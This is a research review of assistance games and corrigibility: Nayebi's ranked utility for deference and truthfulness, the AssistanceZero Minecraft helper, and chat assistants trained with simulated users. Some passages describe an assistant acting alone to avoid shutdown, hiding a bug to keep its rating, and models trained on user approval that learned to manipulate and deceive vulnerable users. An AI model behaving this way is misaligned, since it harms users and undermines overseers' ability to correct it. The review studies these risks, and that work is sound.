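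In a strictly ranked, or lexicographic, utility, a lower part matters only when the higher parts are tied, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first is the same. Nayebi gets a similar effect by multiplying each part by a weight, from α₁ for deference down to α₅ for the task, and adding up the results. The weights must decrease from first to last, with gaps wide enough that

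α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the smallest impact above zero that the fourth part can register. For example, if B = 1 and c = 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet all three conditions.

Suppose everything except deference favours acting alone. Acting then scores −10 for deference, +6 for truthfulness and +1 for the task, a total of −3. Waiting scores +10 for deference but loses 6 for truthfulness, 5 for impact and 1 for the task, a total of −2. Waiting scores 1 point more, so no task reward can make acting the better choice. A similar calculation shows that telling the truth scores at least 5 points more than lying, and avoiding impact scores at least 0.5 more than causing it. The second part makes no difference in a single round, because waiting never disables the switch.

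Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, says only true things, minimizes its impact, and pursues the task only within those limits. This is true whatever the players know and however badly the human chooses, so giving her better information can't make the assistant ask less. In the file-deletion game, always asking made the pair worse off, but this assistant could more than offset that loss by telling her which code it had, provided the impact penalty didn't interfere.

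Nayebi contrasts the five parts with RLHF, which merges everything into one score, and proves that no single reward can guarantee corrigibility across a certain class of environments. But the weighted sum is also a single number, and it protects the human because it rewards deference and honesty directly. The impossibility proof also relies on an action that replaces all the assistant's future rewards with a larger constant, and the single-round game has no such action.

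Corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good result either. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The assistant asks for approval, as it should, and she gets −2 because she approves the action. To guarantee that she benefits on average, Nayebi has to assume that she refuses whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, given what she knows, and that shutdown does no harm on average. She also has to answer every time the assistant asks, like the owner of the household robot that asks before it picks up a mug.

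### How errors add up

A real assistant would have to learn the five parts from data. Nayebi calls the largest possible difference between the learned utility and the true one the model error, and the utility lost through imperfect planning the control error. The chance that the assistant acts without approval, lies or causes avoidable impact is then at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (control error + 4 × model error)

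where Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the margins by which waiting, truth and low impact win. Doubling both errors doubles the limit, and wider margins reduce it. In the example the margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the first bracket is 3.2. If each part could be wrong by 0.001, the weighted total could be wrong by 0.029, and the chance of a violation could be as high as 37 per cent even with perfect planning. The actual chance may be much lower. But designers can't shrink the limit indefinitely by raising the weights, because the weights also multiply the errors.

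Nayebi's abstract describes learning each part to a given mean-squared error, but the proof requires a limit on the largest error in any situation. Developers can use test data to estimate an average error, but not to establish the largest one.

Another difficulty is that, over many rounds, an assistant that earns points by deferring has a reason to avoid being switched off if that would stop it earning more. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the assistant expects the human to switch it off if it asks this time. Acting without asking changes its deference score for this round from +10 to −10, a loss of 20, but staying on could earn it 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 90 points in later rounds.

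Nayebi excludes such cases by requiring every margin to be larger than anything later rounds could add, which is possible only if the assistant discounts the future heavily. The discount factor has to be below 1/10, because later rounds also include rewards with the three largest weights, and these must stay above the fourth. A reward two rounds away then counts for less than a hundredth of its value. The paper's appendix incorrectly gives the limit as 1/3, or lower if the impact measure is sensitive. For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping them equally in every round also shrinks the margins.

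The limit on violations also rises steeply with the number of rounds, because a violation in a heavily discounted round hardly reduces the total that the assistant maximises. At a discount factor of 1/10, three rounds multiply the error by 1 + 10 + 100 = 111. The multi-round guarantee that the human benefits is weaker still, because it requires every safe outcome to be worth the maximum, B, and the error to be zero.

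Nayebi requires any system that the assistant creates to inherit the same five parts. No program can always tell whether an arbitrary system that someone has altered will ever violate corrigibility, since such a program would solve the halting problem. A program can feasibly check a limited number of steps, but the test in Nayebi's proof passes any system whose estimated chance of a violation is below a quarter.

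### Measuring the parts

Nayebi suggests a way to measure each part in current language models, but doesn't report any experiments.

- Deference: the probability the model gives to a token that ends its output.
- Access to the switch: estimates of how the model's actions affect whether people can still reach the switch.
- Truthfulness: fact-checking against retrieved documents, with questions like those in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.
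- Low impact: distances between the model's internal representations.
- Task: an ordinary RLHF score.

Some of these differ greatly from the definitions in the proof. A model can stop writing without having asked for approval. A test of common misconceptions doesn't show whether an assistant accurately reports what it found in someone's files. Nayebi acknowledges that the measures of honesty and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, and that assistants that use tools for hours would need much richer data.

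Even with perfect measurement, the assistant could be unhelpful, because an honest mistake scores the same as a lie and saying nothing earns full marks for truthfulness. With the weights above, a false statement lowers the score by 12 points, while speaking can add at most 2 points for the task. The assistant would therefore keep quiet whenever it thought a statement had more than a one in six chance of being false, even if the human needed to hear it.

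The impact penalty causes a similar problem, because it counts the effects of actions the human has approved. If deleting files counts as impact, the assistant scores higher when she refuses, and it can influence her decision by choosing which true things to tell her. Nayebi's proof assumes that some truthful message always leads to no impact, which may not be possible when the task is to change something.

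### What the assistant never learns

In Overman and Bayati's scheme, people have to list the unsafe actions in advance, and the assistant learns when to ask about those actions only. If nobody had listed booking the wrong train as unsafe, the assistant would learn never to ask about trains, however much the human preferred the later one. The gridworld experiment also gave no reward for reaching the goal. The tool-use experiment rewarded finished tasks, but it took those rewards from annotated scenarios rather than learning them from the user.

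Nayebi's assistant would ask about the train because it asks about everything. It could learn the human's preferences through the task part of its utility, but those preferences can't affect whether it defers. If she approved the wrong train by mistake, the assistant would book it, whereas the one that Milli and colleagues studied might recognise the mistake. However, a faulty model of what she wants would never lead Nayebi's assistant to overrule her.

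## The Minecraft building game

Assistants that must work out what someone wants have so far had few possibilities to consider. Malik and colleagues' kitchen had at most six recipes, and the block game had two shapes. Cassidy Laidlaw and seven colleagues, including Russell and Anca Dragan, wanted to know whether assistance games could still be solved when the goals were much more complicated. *AssistanceZero* describes a game in which an assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft, a video game about building with cubic blocks. The assistant can't see the plan for the house, and they estimate that there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans.

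### The hidden plan

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game has the same parts as CIRL.

| Element | In the Minecraft game |
|---|---|
| World states | The block in each cell of an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and where the players are |
| Actions, the same for both players | Move, place a block, break a block or do nothing |
| Transitions | Blocks appear and disappear as the players place and break them |
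| Reward parameter, θ | The plan, which gives the right block for every cell |
| Reward | The fall in edit distance, the smallest number of placements and breakages that would turn the grid into the planned house |
| Prior | A random draw from a collection of houses that people built for an earlier study |

There are ten kinds of block, counting air. If a player puts stone where the plan has stone, both players earn 1. If a player builds where the plan has air, both lose 1, and they get it back when one of them breaks the block. (The paper's text describes the reward this way, but its printed formula has the opposite sign.) A correct block earns the same whoever places it, so the reward doesn't directly count the human's effort or any wish she might have to build a particular part, such as the roof, herself.

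Real houses have level walls and matching roofs, so the assistant can infer a lot from a few blocks. If all 10⁴⁰⁰ plans were equally likely, the game would be hopeless, because one block would reveal nothing about the next. The assistant trained on some houses from the collection and was tested on others. It could help with houses it had never seen, but they came from the same source as its prior. An assistant whose prior left out the house someone wanted would have a harder task, and the experiments didn't cover that case.

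The players can't talk, so the assistant learns about the plan only by watching the human. Laidlaw and colleagues fix the human's policy in advance, as Fern and colleagues did, and look for the assistant's best response. They formally define the human's policy as depending only on her plan and the current state of the grid. They cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that an optimal human needs nothing more, but in that result she also considers the assistant's belief, from which she can work out what it still needs to learn.

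### Why trial and error failed

The first method they tried was proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning. PPO plays many games with its current policy, then makes the actions that led to more reward than expected a little more likely. It easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan. When it couldn't, an assistant with a memory of the game so far built none of the house. The simulated human took 203 actions with this assistant, about the same as the 200 it took alone. (These counts, and those below, include only placing and breaking blocks.)

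The reward explains much of this failure. If a block has a probability p of being right, placing it is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, which is positive only if p is more than a half. An untrained assistant choosing among ten kinds of block and hundreds of cells is nearly always wrong. It therefore learns early on that doing nothing, which is worth 0, is better than building. To make building worthwhile, it would first have to predict the plan well, but PPO gives it only a faint and noisy signal to learn from. The shared reward also rises and falls with the human's actions, and even a sensible guess sometimes turns out to be wrong.

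Laidlaw and colleagues tried several ways to make the signal clearer. Removing the assistant's memory raised its share of the house to 2 per cent. Rewarding it only for its own blocks raised the share to 3.5 per cent, and extra training in choosing the right kind of block raised it to 7 per cent. They warn that an assistant with its own reward is no longer playing an assistance game and could be dangerous, because it might earn more reward by stopping the human from placing blocks and placing them itself.

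Some of the PPO assistants were also trained to predict the plan. Those with a memory still built less than 1 per cent of the house. So besides making predictions, the assistant needed a way to use them when choosing its actions.

### Prediction and planning

Their solution, also called AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess better than any person. AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates how good each position is, while a tree search tries out sequences of moves before the program chooses one. The search can do this because it knows the rules. In the building game, an assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or which blocks will earn a reward, so AssistanceZero's network has to predict both. It has four outputs:

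- how promising each of the assistant's actions is
- how much reward the players can still expect
- how likely each kind of block is in each cell of the plan
- how likely the human is to take each action next

The search uses these outputs to simulate the game:

1. It chooses an action for the assistant, favouring actions that did well in earlier simulations, that the network recommends or that it has rarely tried.
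2. It draws an action for the human from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the new state of the grid and estimates the reward.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't explored, where the network estimates the remaining reward.

After 100 simulations during training, or 20 in the tests, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often.

To estimate the reward in the third step, the search averages over the possible plans:

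estimated reward = Σ p(θ | h′) R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ)

Here h′ is the history of the game, including the simulated actions. The reward depends on one block at a time, so there is no need to add up all 10⁴⁰⁰ terms, which no computer could do. If there is an 80 per cent chance that a cell should contain stone and a 20 per cent chance that it should be empty, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, whatever the rest of the house looks like. The network therefore needs only ten probabilities for each cell. The office-supplies game allowed a similar shortcut, since the assistant's best choice depended only on the average of θ.

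Because h′ includes the human's simulated action, the search can account for what the assistant would learn from that action. For example, it could find that the assistant should work on the foundation until the human has started the roof.

During training, the program has access to the plan and the simulated human's next action, so it can correct the network's predictions at every step. This feedback is much clearer than the reward PPO learns from, but it requires many examples in which developers already know θ. Those are easy to get from a collection of finished houses, but would be much harder to get for people's values.

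The network also tended to fit its predictions too closely to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions. In a smaller test, removing this penalty cut the share of the house that the assistant built from 25 to 18 per cent, and removing the assistant's memory cut that share to about zero.

They tested each assistant on 1,000 games with new houses. The simulated human in this test had learned by imitating real players.

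| | House completed | Human model's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No assistant** | 71% | 200 | – |
| **PPO with memory** | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| **Best version of PPO** | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| **AssistanceZero** | 80% | 158 | 27% |

With AssistanceZero, the human model finished more of the house with 21 per cent fewer actions, or about 30 per cent fewer per unit of house completed. The assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training and let the network choose its actions directly, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during the game. However, it had trained with the same human model used in this test, so the result doesn't show how it would do with any other partner.

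### Eight models of a builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models to find out which makes the best training partner. They first recorded five people building 18 houses, nine alone and nine with help from an experienced player who couldn't see the plan.

Two of the models learned to maximize reward without using these recordings, one through PPO and the other through AlphaZero. The PPO model included some randomness to approximate a Boltzmann-rational human. Three more models learned to imitate the people in the recordings, one from the games people played alone, one from the games they played with a helper, and one from both. The last three used piKL, which starts from an imitation model and adds a tree search for actions that earn reward.

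The table compares four of the models with real people. The first column shows the probability each model gave to the action a person took when playing alone. These are geometric averages calculated from the paper's cross-entropy scores, assuming natural logarithms.

| | Probability of the person's action | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PPO** | 1 in 200,000 | 96% | 100% |
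| **AlphaZero** | 1 in 940 | 97% | 100% |
| **Imitation, all recordings** | 1 in 7 | 17% | 71% |
| **piKL, all recordings** | 1 in 7 | 44% | 91% |
| **Real people** | – | 42% | 95% |

The models that maximised reward built much faster than people but predicted people's actions badly. PPO did worse than a uniform guess among the game's 20,000 or so actions, presumably because the blocks can be placed in many good orders and PPO assigns too much probability to its own. The imitation models predicted people well but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the models' small errors accumulate. A misplaced block creates a situation unlike those in the recordings, where the model is more likely to make another mistake.

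The piKL models predicted people's actions almost as well as the imitation models and built at about the same speed as people. A single setting controls how closely piKL follows the imitation model, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose its value partly to match people's speed, so the similarity is partly by design. The model completed 60 per cent of the house in five minutes at a lower value and 36 per cent at a higher one.

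Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all of them. Without an assistant, the human models took a median of 241 actions. Assistants trained with reward-maximising models cut this to 227 and 212, those trained with imitation models to between 190 and 204, and those trained with piKL models to between 176 and 182. Three of the eight test partners were piKL models, which favours the assistants trained with piKL models. But when paired with imitation models, those assistants also did about as well as the ones trained with imitation models.

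As in Milli and Dragan's experiment, the model that best predicted people's actions wasn't the most useful for an assistant. The results are also evidence against the common assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational, although PPO only approximates Boltzmann-rational behavior and a different amount of randomness might have worked better.

A poor match between an assistant and its partner can be worse than no help. The PPO model took 389 actions when it built alone. It took more with each of the eight assistants, including 537 with one of them. No real person builds like that model, but someone with unusual habits could have a similar problem.

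For the rest of their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL model trained on all the recordings. Its search assumes that the other player will do nothing, so its planning gives it no reason to teach, though the model may have learned some teaching behavior from people who had a helper.

### Comparison with imitation

Developers usually train language models first to predict human writing. They then fine-tune the models on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and often continue with RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues reproduced the first two steps in Minecraft. They had an imitation model build 10,000 houses, removed the plans from the records, and trained a network to predict the model's actions. This network works as an autocomplete assistant, building when it predicts the human's next action with high confidence. They then fine-tuned the network on the recordings of the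 experienced helper.

With the piKL model in the human's role, the fine-tuned assistant built about 3 per cent of the house and reduced the number of actions the human model took from 245 to 241. AssistanceZero built 26 per cent and reduced the number to 179.

AssistanceZero did much better in this comparison, but the two assistants were trained very differently. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded games of expert help to imitate, while AssistanceZero had about eight million steps of simulated practice in which every block was scored against the true plan. Companies that train language models usually have far more than nine demonstrations, so the same gap might not appear there.

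Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test RLHF itself. They explain that raters would struggle to judge single actions, since more than half of the assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step left is better than a step up. Raters could perhaps compare longer clips instead. Without a test of RLHF, the experiments can't show that assistance games produce better assistants than RLHF does.

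### Sixteen people and an expert

Sixteen people took part in the human study. Each built one house five times, following a transparent blueprint that the assistants couldn't see. The first attempt was practice, and the other four were alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. Because everyone tried all four conditions, differences in skill between participants couldn't distort the comparison. People also get faster with repetition, so the researchers balanced the order of the conditions across participants. They didn't tell participants which assistant they were playing with or whether the assistants differed.

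| Assistant | Average helpfulness, out of 5 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervised fine-tuning** | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| **AssistanceZero** | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| **Expert human** | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone, although the paper shows the size of the reduction only in a chart. One caption describes the assistant as nearly as helpful as the expert, but the main text reports a sizeable gap, which fits the ratings better. Still, the assistant clearly helped people it had never played with, after training with a model based on only five other people.

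The assistant sometimes behaved as one would hope a human helper would. After a participant outlined a foundation, it dug out the blocks inside. When someone started a roof, it continued the work while she built elsewhere. In another game, it built the walls one block too high, and when the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. Participants particularly liked how it learned from corrections.

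Laidlaw and colleagues describe some of this behaviour as understanding pragmatic communication. But a literal assistant could also have learned from the broken block, because someone acting as if alone would remove a block that didn't belong, and the tops of walls are usually level. The study didn't test whether people learn to teach the assistant, since each participant built only one house with it.

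A house plan is also an unusually convenient goal, because the participants received a finished plan that never changed and the computer could score every block exactly. Someone designing her own house might change her mind halfway through, or want a cosy kitchen without knowing which blocks would make it cosy.

The game also leaves out the situations that make deference important. The human has no off switch, and the assistant can't ask permission, although it could place a block and see whether she breaks it. A wrong block does no lasting harm because either player can remove it. Both players can see the whole grid, so the assistant can't hide its mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive that RLHF creates. They base this argument on where the reward comes from, and the Minecraft experiments don't test it.

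### Later work

Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* presents an open-source Minecraft assistant that follows the same approach but also learns from its users. After each game, the software trains an updated assistant on a recording of the player's actions. This could help the assistant adapt to habits that five people's recordings don't capture, but Gensyn gives no measurements of how well it works.

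Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that AssistanceZero does well in experiments but has no proof that it plays optimally. Their algorithms come with a guarantee, but computing time grows with the number of possible values of θ, so the algorithms couldn't handle the game's 10⁴⁰⁰ plans.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose using their method to train chat assistants, with a language model playing the human. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) argues that training on an inferred reward often encourages assistants to complete tasks on their own when they should leave important decisions to the human. Its method instead trains a language model to increase the human's empowerment, meaning her ability to bring about the changes she wants, and uses existing text without new human feedback. On difficult coding problems, it raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 per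 cent over a fine-tuned baseline.

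## Language-model assistants trained with simulated users

A computer could score every block in the Minecraft game because it had the blueprint. Conversations have no equivalent, so *AssistanceZero* proposes that developers of chat assistants write a large collection of tasks and show each one to the language model that plays the user, but not to the assistant.

| Element | In a conversation |
|---|---|
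| World states | All the messages so far |
| Actions | Sending a message or, for the user, ending the conversation |
| Reward parameter, θ | A written description of the task |
| Reward | A score from another language model, the judge, which reads the task and decides whether the conversation completed it |
| Prior | A random draw from the collection of tasks |

The simulated user's policy is fixed, as in the Minecraft experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest prompting a model to act like a user who has the task, and perhaps training it further on real chats. They also describe a version for programming, in which θ is a set of tests that the finished code must pass.

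### Why the assistant should ask

Suppose a user wants a program that splits a text file into words, and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting to keep the capital letters. The pair receive a reward of 1 for the right program, minus 0.1 if she has to answer a question, or 0.3 if she has to spot and correct a wrong guess. Their reward is 0.9 if the assistant asks first and averages 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 if it guesses.

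Asking is only slightly better here, and if a correction lowered her payoff by 0.2, guessing would be worth 0.92. But if she overlooked half of the wrong guesses, guessing would be worth only 0.74. Laidlaw and colleagues expect questions to help most when a task is too complex to describe in one or two messages. A reward for completing the task doesn't account for the user's effort, so designers have to add a penalty for it or the assistant may ask too much.

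RLHF usually rates one reply at a time, which makes a question look less useful than a finished program. It also rewards programs that only seem to work. In the proposed game, code that crashes on empty files fails a hidden test even if the user never notices the fault, so the assistant has a reason to look for bugs the user would miss. Scoring by a language model is a weaker safeguard than a test. The model is given the task, so fooling the user isn't enough, but it can also misjudge what it reads, like the evaluator who saw only an installation log.

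### Rewards that look ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, built something close to this. They trained a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, while GPT-4o-mini played users who wanted to write a document, solve a coding problem or solve a hard maths problem. To score a possible reply, their program simulated the next few turns and calculated

reward = match with the hidden solution − length penalty + judged interactivity

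In one of their examples, a user asks for a program much like the one above. A judge that rated each reply on its own preferred code full of arbitrary assumptions to a reply that asked the user about them. Comparing each reply with the hidden solution gave both a score of zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher only when the score was based on a simulation of what happened after each reply.

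The table compares the original model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, and a version that kept learning from new simulations.

| | Original | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Similarity to the hidden document, out of 100** | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| **Coding problems solved** | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| **Maths problems solved** | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| **Interactivity when writing documents, out of 100** | 46 | 62 | 92 |

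Only part of this reward fits the definition of an assistance game. The match with the hidden solution depends on θ, and the length penalty represents effort the user would want to save. But the judge rewards an engaging conversation whether or not it helps. The published formula weights the parts equally, so if training used the same scales as the table, the gain in interactivity on documents added ten times as much to the reward as the gain in similarity.

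A separate test suggests that the model learned to ask for clarification more often but did not learn very well when to ask. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent for the original model, but also on 28 per cent of clear questions, up from 10 per cent.

CollabLLM nevertheless did better than the original model when Wu and colleagues had 201 online workers each write a document with one of the three assistants. Its users reported 17.6 per cent higher satisfaction and took 10.4 per cent less time. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another said CollabLLM had asked for information it already had.

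Another approach is to reward the question itself. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, measured how much an exchange raised the probability that a model gave to the user's true goal:

reward = log P(goal after the answer) − log P(goal before the question)

They averaged this over the tokens in the goal, and staying silent earned 0. They trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent in τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use software to deal with customers of a shop or an airline. The agent's average success rate rose from 15.4 to 17.8 per cent, with 1.3 questions per task. An untrained questioner, which asked 4.2 questions per task, and a questioner trained to score well with a judge of question quality both left the agent slightly worse off than no questions at all. The improvement is weak evidence because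 it amounts to about two more successes among 115 shop tasks and one or two among 50 airline tasks.

This reward comes from the hidden goal, but the assistant earns it for learning θ, not for using it. In CIRL, information is valuable only if it leads to better actions. The assistant could therefore earn a reward for asking about a detail that makes no difference to the booking, even though the question would be worthless in CIRL.

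### Simulated users who are too easy to help

Deng and colleagues found that their reward worked badly with an overly helpful simulated user. If the user reveals her whole goal in reply to "Can you tell me more?", the assistant's best response is to ask vague questions. They therefore trained with a stricter simulator that gave out information only when a question was specific and relevant. The assistant that asked vague questions had made the same kind of mistake as a pragmatic robot with a person who isn't teaching, because it had learned a best response to a kind of user who doesn't exist. The strict simulator is also a guess about how people behave, and real customers often volunteer more information than they are asked for.

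A simulated user that states its entire task in its first message would leave the assistant with nothing to infer. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) addresses a related problem, which is that a simulator rewarded for covering its task during training can score well by paraphrasing it. The method gives the simulator only an abstract version of the task and scores its coverage against the full version. It adds a second reward from a classifier trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones.

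Current simulators still differ noticeably from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who took the simulated user's place in 165 τ-bench tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to real users, and humans scored 92.7.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences matter to the people an assistant later serves. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant and varied only the simulated user. The simplest simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model that followed role-playing instructions adapted from CollabLLM. A second began each conversation with a real user's first message, and a third also adopted a personality trait, such as impatience. For the fourth, they fine-tuned the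 same model on real users' messages from about 269,000 ChatGPT conversations.

Each simulator had a short summary of what a real user had wanted. Two judges saw this summary and the conversation, while the assistant saw only the conversation. The reward therefore depended on a task hidden from the assistant, as the definition requires. However, a summary of a past chat leaves out anything the user wanted but never mentioned.

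The table shows how many checklist items each assistant satisfied on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real users, and how the judges scored each assistant with two of the simulators.

| Training partner | WildBench items satisfied | Score with simplest role-player | Score with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| **Role-player** | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
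| **With real first messages** | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| **With personalities too** | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| **Fine-tuned on real users** | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

All four trained assistants did almost equally well with the simplest role-player, so a developer who tested only with it would see no reason to prefer one of them. Their performance differed with the fine-tuned simulator, which was vaguer and held back more information.

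In the human study, 283 people chose between two assistants' replies at each turn while working on a piece of writing. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1 per cent of the time, and to the one trained with the simplest role-player 57.3 per cent of the time. The assistant trained with the role-player had improved greatly with a simulated user, but people preferred it to the untrained one only 50.6 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

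Some of this gap may come from the opening messages, since the fine-tuned simulator also started with real ones and the human study didn't include the two improved role-players. On WildBench, real first messages account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point difference between the simplest role-player and the fine-tuned simulator.

The result also seems to conflict with CollabLLM, whose assistant was trained with a role-player and still pleased its users. Suh and colleagues even took their judges' rubric from that project. But CollabLLM used a larger assistant and a different simulator, compared replies with finished solutions, and rewarded interactivity directly. Any of these could explain the difference, so the two studies together don't show that role-players are useless.

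Using a larger model to simulate the user improved the assistant only if the simulator had learned from real users. When Suh and colleagues increased their fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters, it predicted users' messages better, and the WildBench score of the assistant trained with it rose from 60.7 to 64.8 per cent. Larger models that only role-played the user brought no significant gain. In these conversations, the simulator that predicted users better also trained a better assistant, unlike in Minecraft, where the model that best predicted people's actions was not the best training partner.

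Even a good simulator can become an inaccurate model of people during training. It learned from records of people talking to ChatGPT, and as the new assistant changes, it may produce conversations unlike any in those records. The simulator's replies then become less realistic, and the assistant can learn to exploit them. Suh and colleagues suggest simulating only a few turns, starting from the middle of real conversations, or collecting new human data as the assistant changes. However, a short simulation may end before the benefit of asking a question early appears.

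### When the simulated user gives the reward

Judges are expensive to run, so in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had the simulated user also rate the assistant. Before each new message, the simulator writes private thoughts about the assistant's last reply and rates it from 1 to 5. They trained the simulator on real conversations, with ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro had estimated from the users' messages.

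They then trained an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters to earn the highest average rating, using a 4-billion-parameter simulator. The assistant's WildBench score rose from 28.8 to 41.4 per cent. Training with the same simulator and a separate judge produced almost the same score, 41.1 per cent, but took more than twice as much computation. When a role-player replaced the simulator in the training with a judge, the score fell only to 39.8 per cent, a much smaller effect of realism than Suh and colleagues found.

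Using these ratings to reward the assistant changes the game, because its reward now depends on the simulated user's opinion. Naous and colleagues deliberately restrict the simulated user's thoughts to things a real user could notice. This makes the simulation more realistic, but a bug the simulated user can't see doesn't lower the assistant's reward. If admitting to the bug would lower the rating, the assistant has an incentive not to disclose it. The simulated ratings also predict real ones imperfectly. In 909 conversations that people had rated, the simulator's average ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with theirs, compared with 0.24 for a role-playing model of the same size.

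The experiment doesn't show whether the assistant learned to please at the user's expense. The comparison judge also rated individual replies based on the conversation so far, so the study didn't directly compare approval with completion of a hidden task. Gemini 3.1 Pro both supplied the training ratings and graded the benchmark answers. No real people used the trained assistants.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on simulated users' approval, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else properly. Such behaviour would barely change an average benchmark score. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns of a milder version, in which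 a simulator tends to agree with the assistant's errors and the assistant learns to seek the simulator's approval instead of completing the task.

### Empowerment instead of a hidden task

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Evan Ellis and colleagues, uses no hidden task, judge or simulated user during training. It measures the human's empowerment as the mutual information between her next action and the future text, or how much her action tells you about what follows. When her next words are easy to predict, typing them gives her little influence, so the assistant should type them for her and stop when she has a real choice to make.

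The method cuts a finished program at a random point and has a language model estimate the probability of the continuation up to each possible length. It then trains the assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. In the cooking game, this assistant would prepare the bread and meat that both dishes need, then let the human choose between more bread and tomatoes.

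Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a substitute for the human's reward within an assistance game. Empowerment doesn't depend on θ, so the assistant needs no explicit belief about her goal. The assistant still infers something about her goal, because what she has written so far makes some continuations more likely than others, as when it could finish the soup once she had added tomatoes.

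In the human study, 18 people each worked on a programming problem with two assistants, in a random order. Fourteen preferred the empowering assistant to an untrained model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of the empowering assistant's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the untrained model's. But the empowering assistant made far fewer suggestions, so these averages imply that each person accepted about 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the untrained model's. People seem to have valued fewer interruptions more than extra text. The study doesn't show how the empowering assistant would compare with one that asks about the user's goal.

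The training programs also came from a language model, Gemma 3. The same model played the programmer in the main simulated tests, although the method also did well with a different model in that role. Ellis and colleagues kept programs that failed their tests, which matters because a common mistake is as predictable as a correct line, and an assistant that completes whatever is predictable will complete the mistake too. Rewarding the assistant for passing hidden tests would give it an incentive to correct the mistake.

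## What a game must state before it can be tested

Whether an assistant should ask before it acts depends on the game. In the off-switch game, an unsure assistant should usually wait for the human. In the file-deletion game, it should sometimes run its code without asking her, and in the block-building game it can't ask at all. A game therefore has to be specified before an assistant's behaviour can count as evidence for or against it. The table lists the assumptions of each of the eight games, one prediction, and an observation that would refute that prediction.

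| Game | Players | Payoff | Who knows what | Human model | Solution concept | Prediction | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office supplies | Human, assistant | Shared | Only she knows θ | Best response to an assistant that expects an expert | Mutual best responses | At θ = 0.49 she makes one of each | She makes two staples, though she knows how the assistant learns |
| Block building | Human, assistant | Shared | Only she knows the shape | She expects a literal assistant | Chain of best responses | People who want the tall shape put the third block on top | They often put it at the side |
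| Off switch | Human, assistant | Shared | She knows U, the assistant has a belief | She errs with probability e | Assistant's best response | When 95% sure, it waits if e is below 0.095 | It acts alone when e is 0.05 |
| File deletion | Human, assistant | Shared | She knows the system version, the assistant knows the code | Perfectly rational | Optimal policy pair | It asks about modern code only | It asks about legacy code too |
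| Shared thermostat | Several people, one assistant | Each person has her own, the assistant combines them | Each knows her own ideal | Each cares mainly about the living room | Equilibrium among the people | They exaggerate under the mean but not the median | They heat their bedrooms the same way under both |
| Oversight Game | Human, assistant | Separate, linked by a potential | Both see the current state | She learns from her own payoff | Equilibrium | Autonomy that benefits the assistant never harms her | The assistant gains by asking less and she loses |
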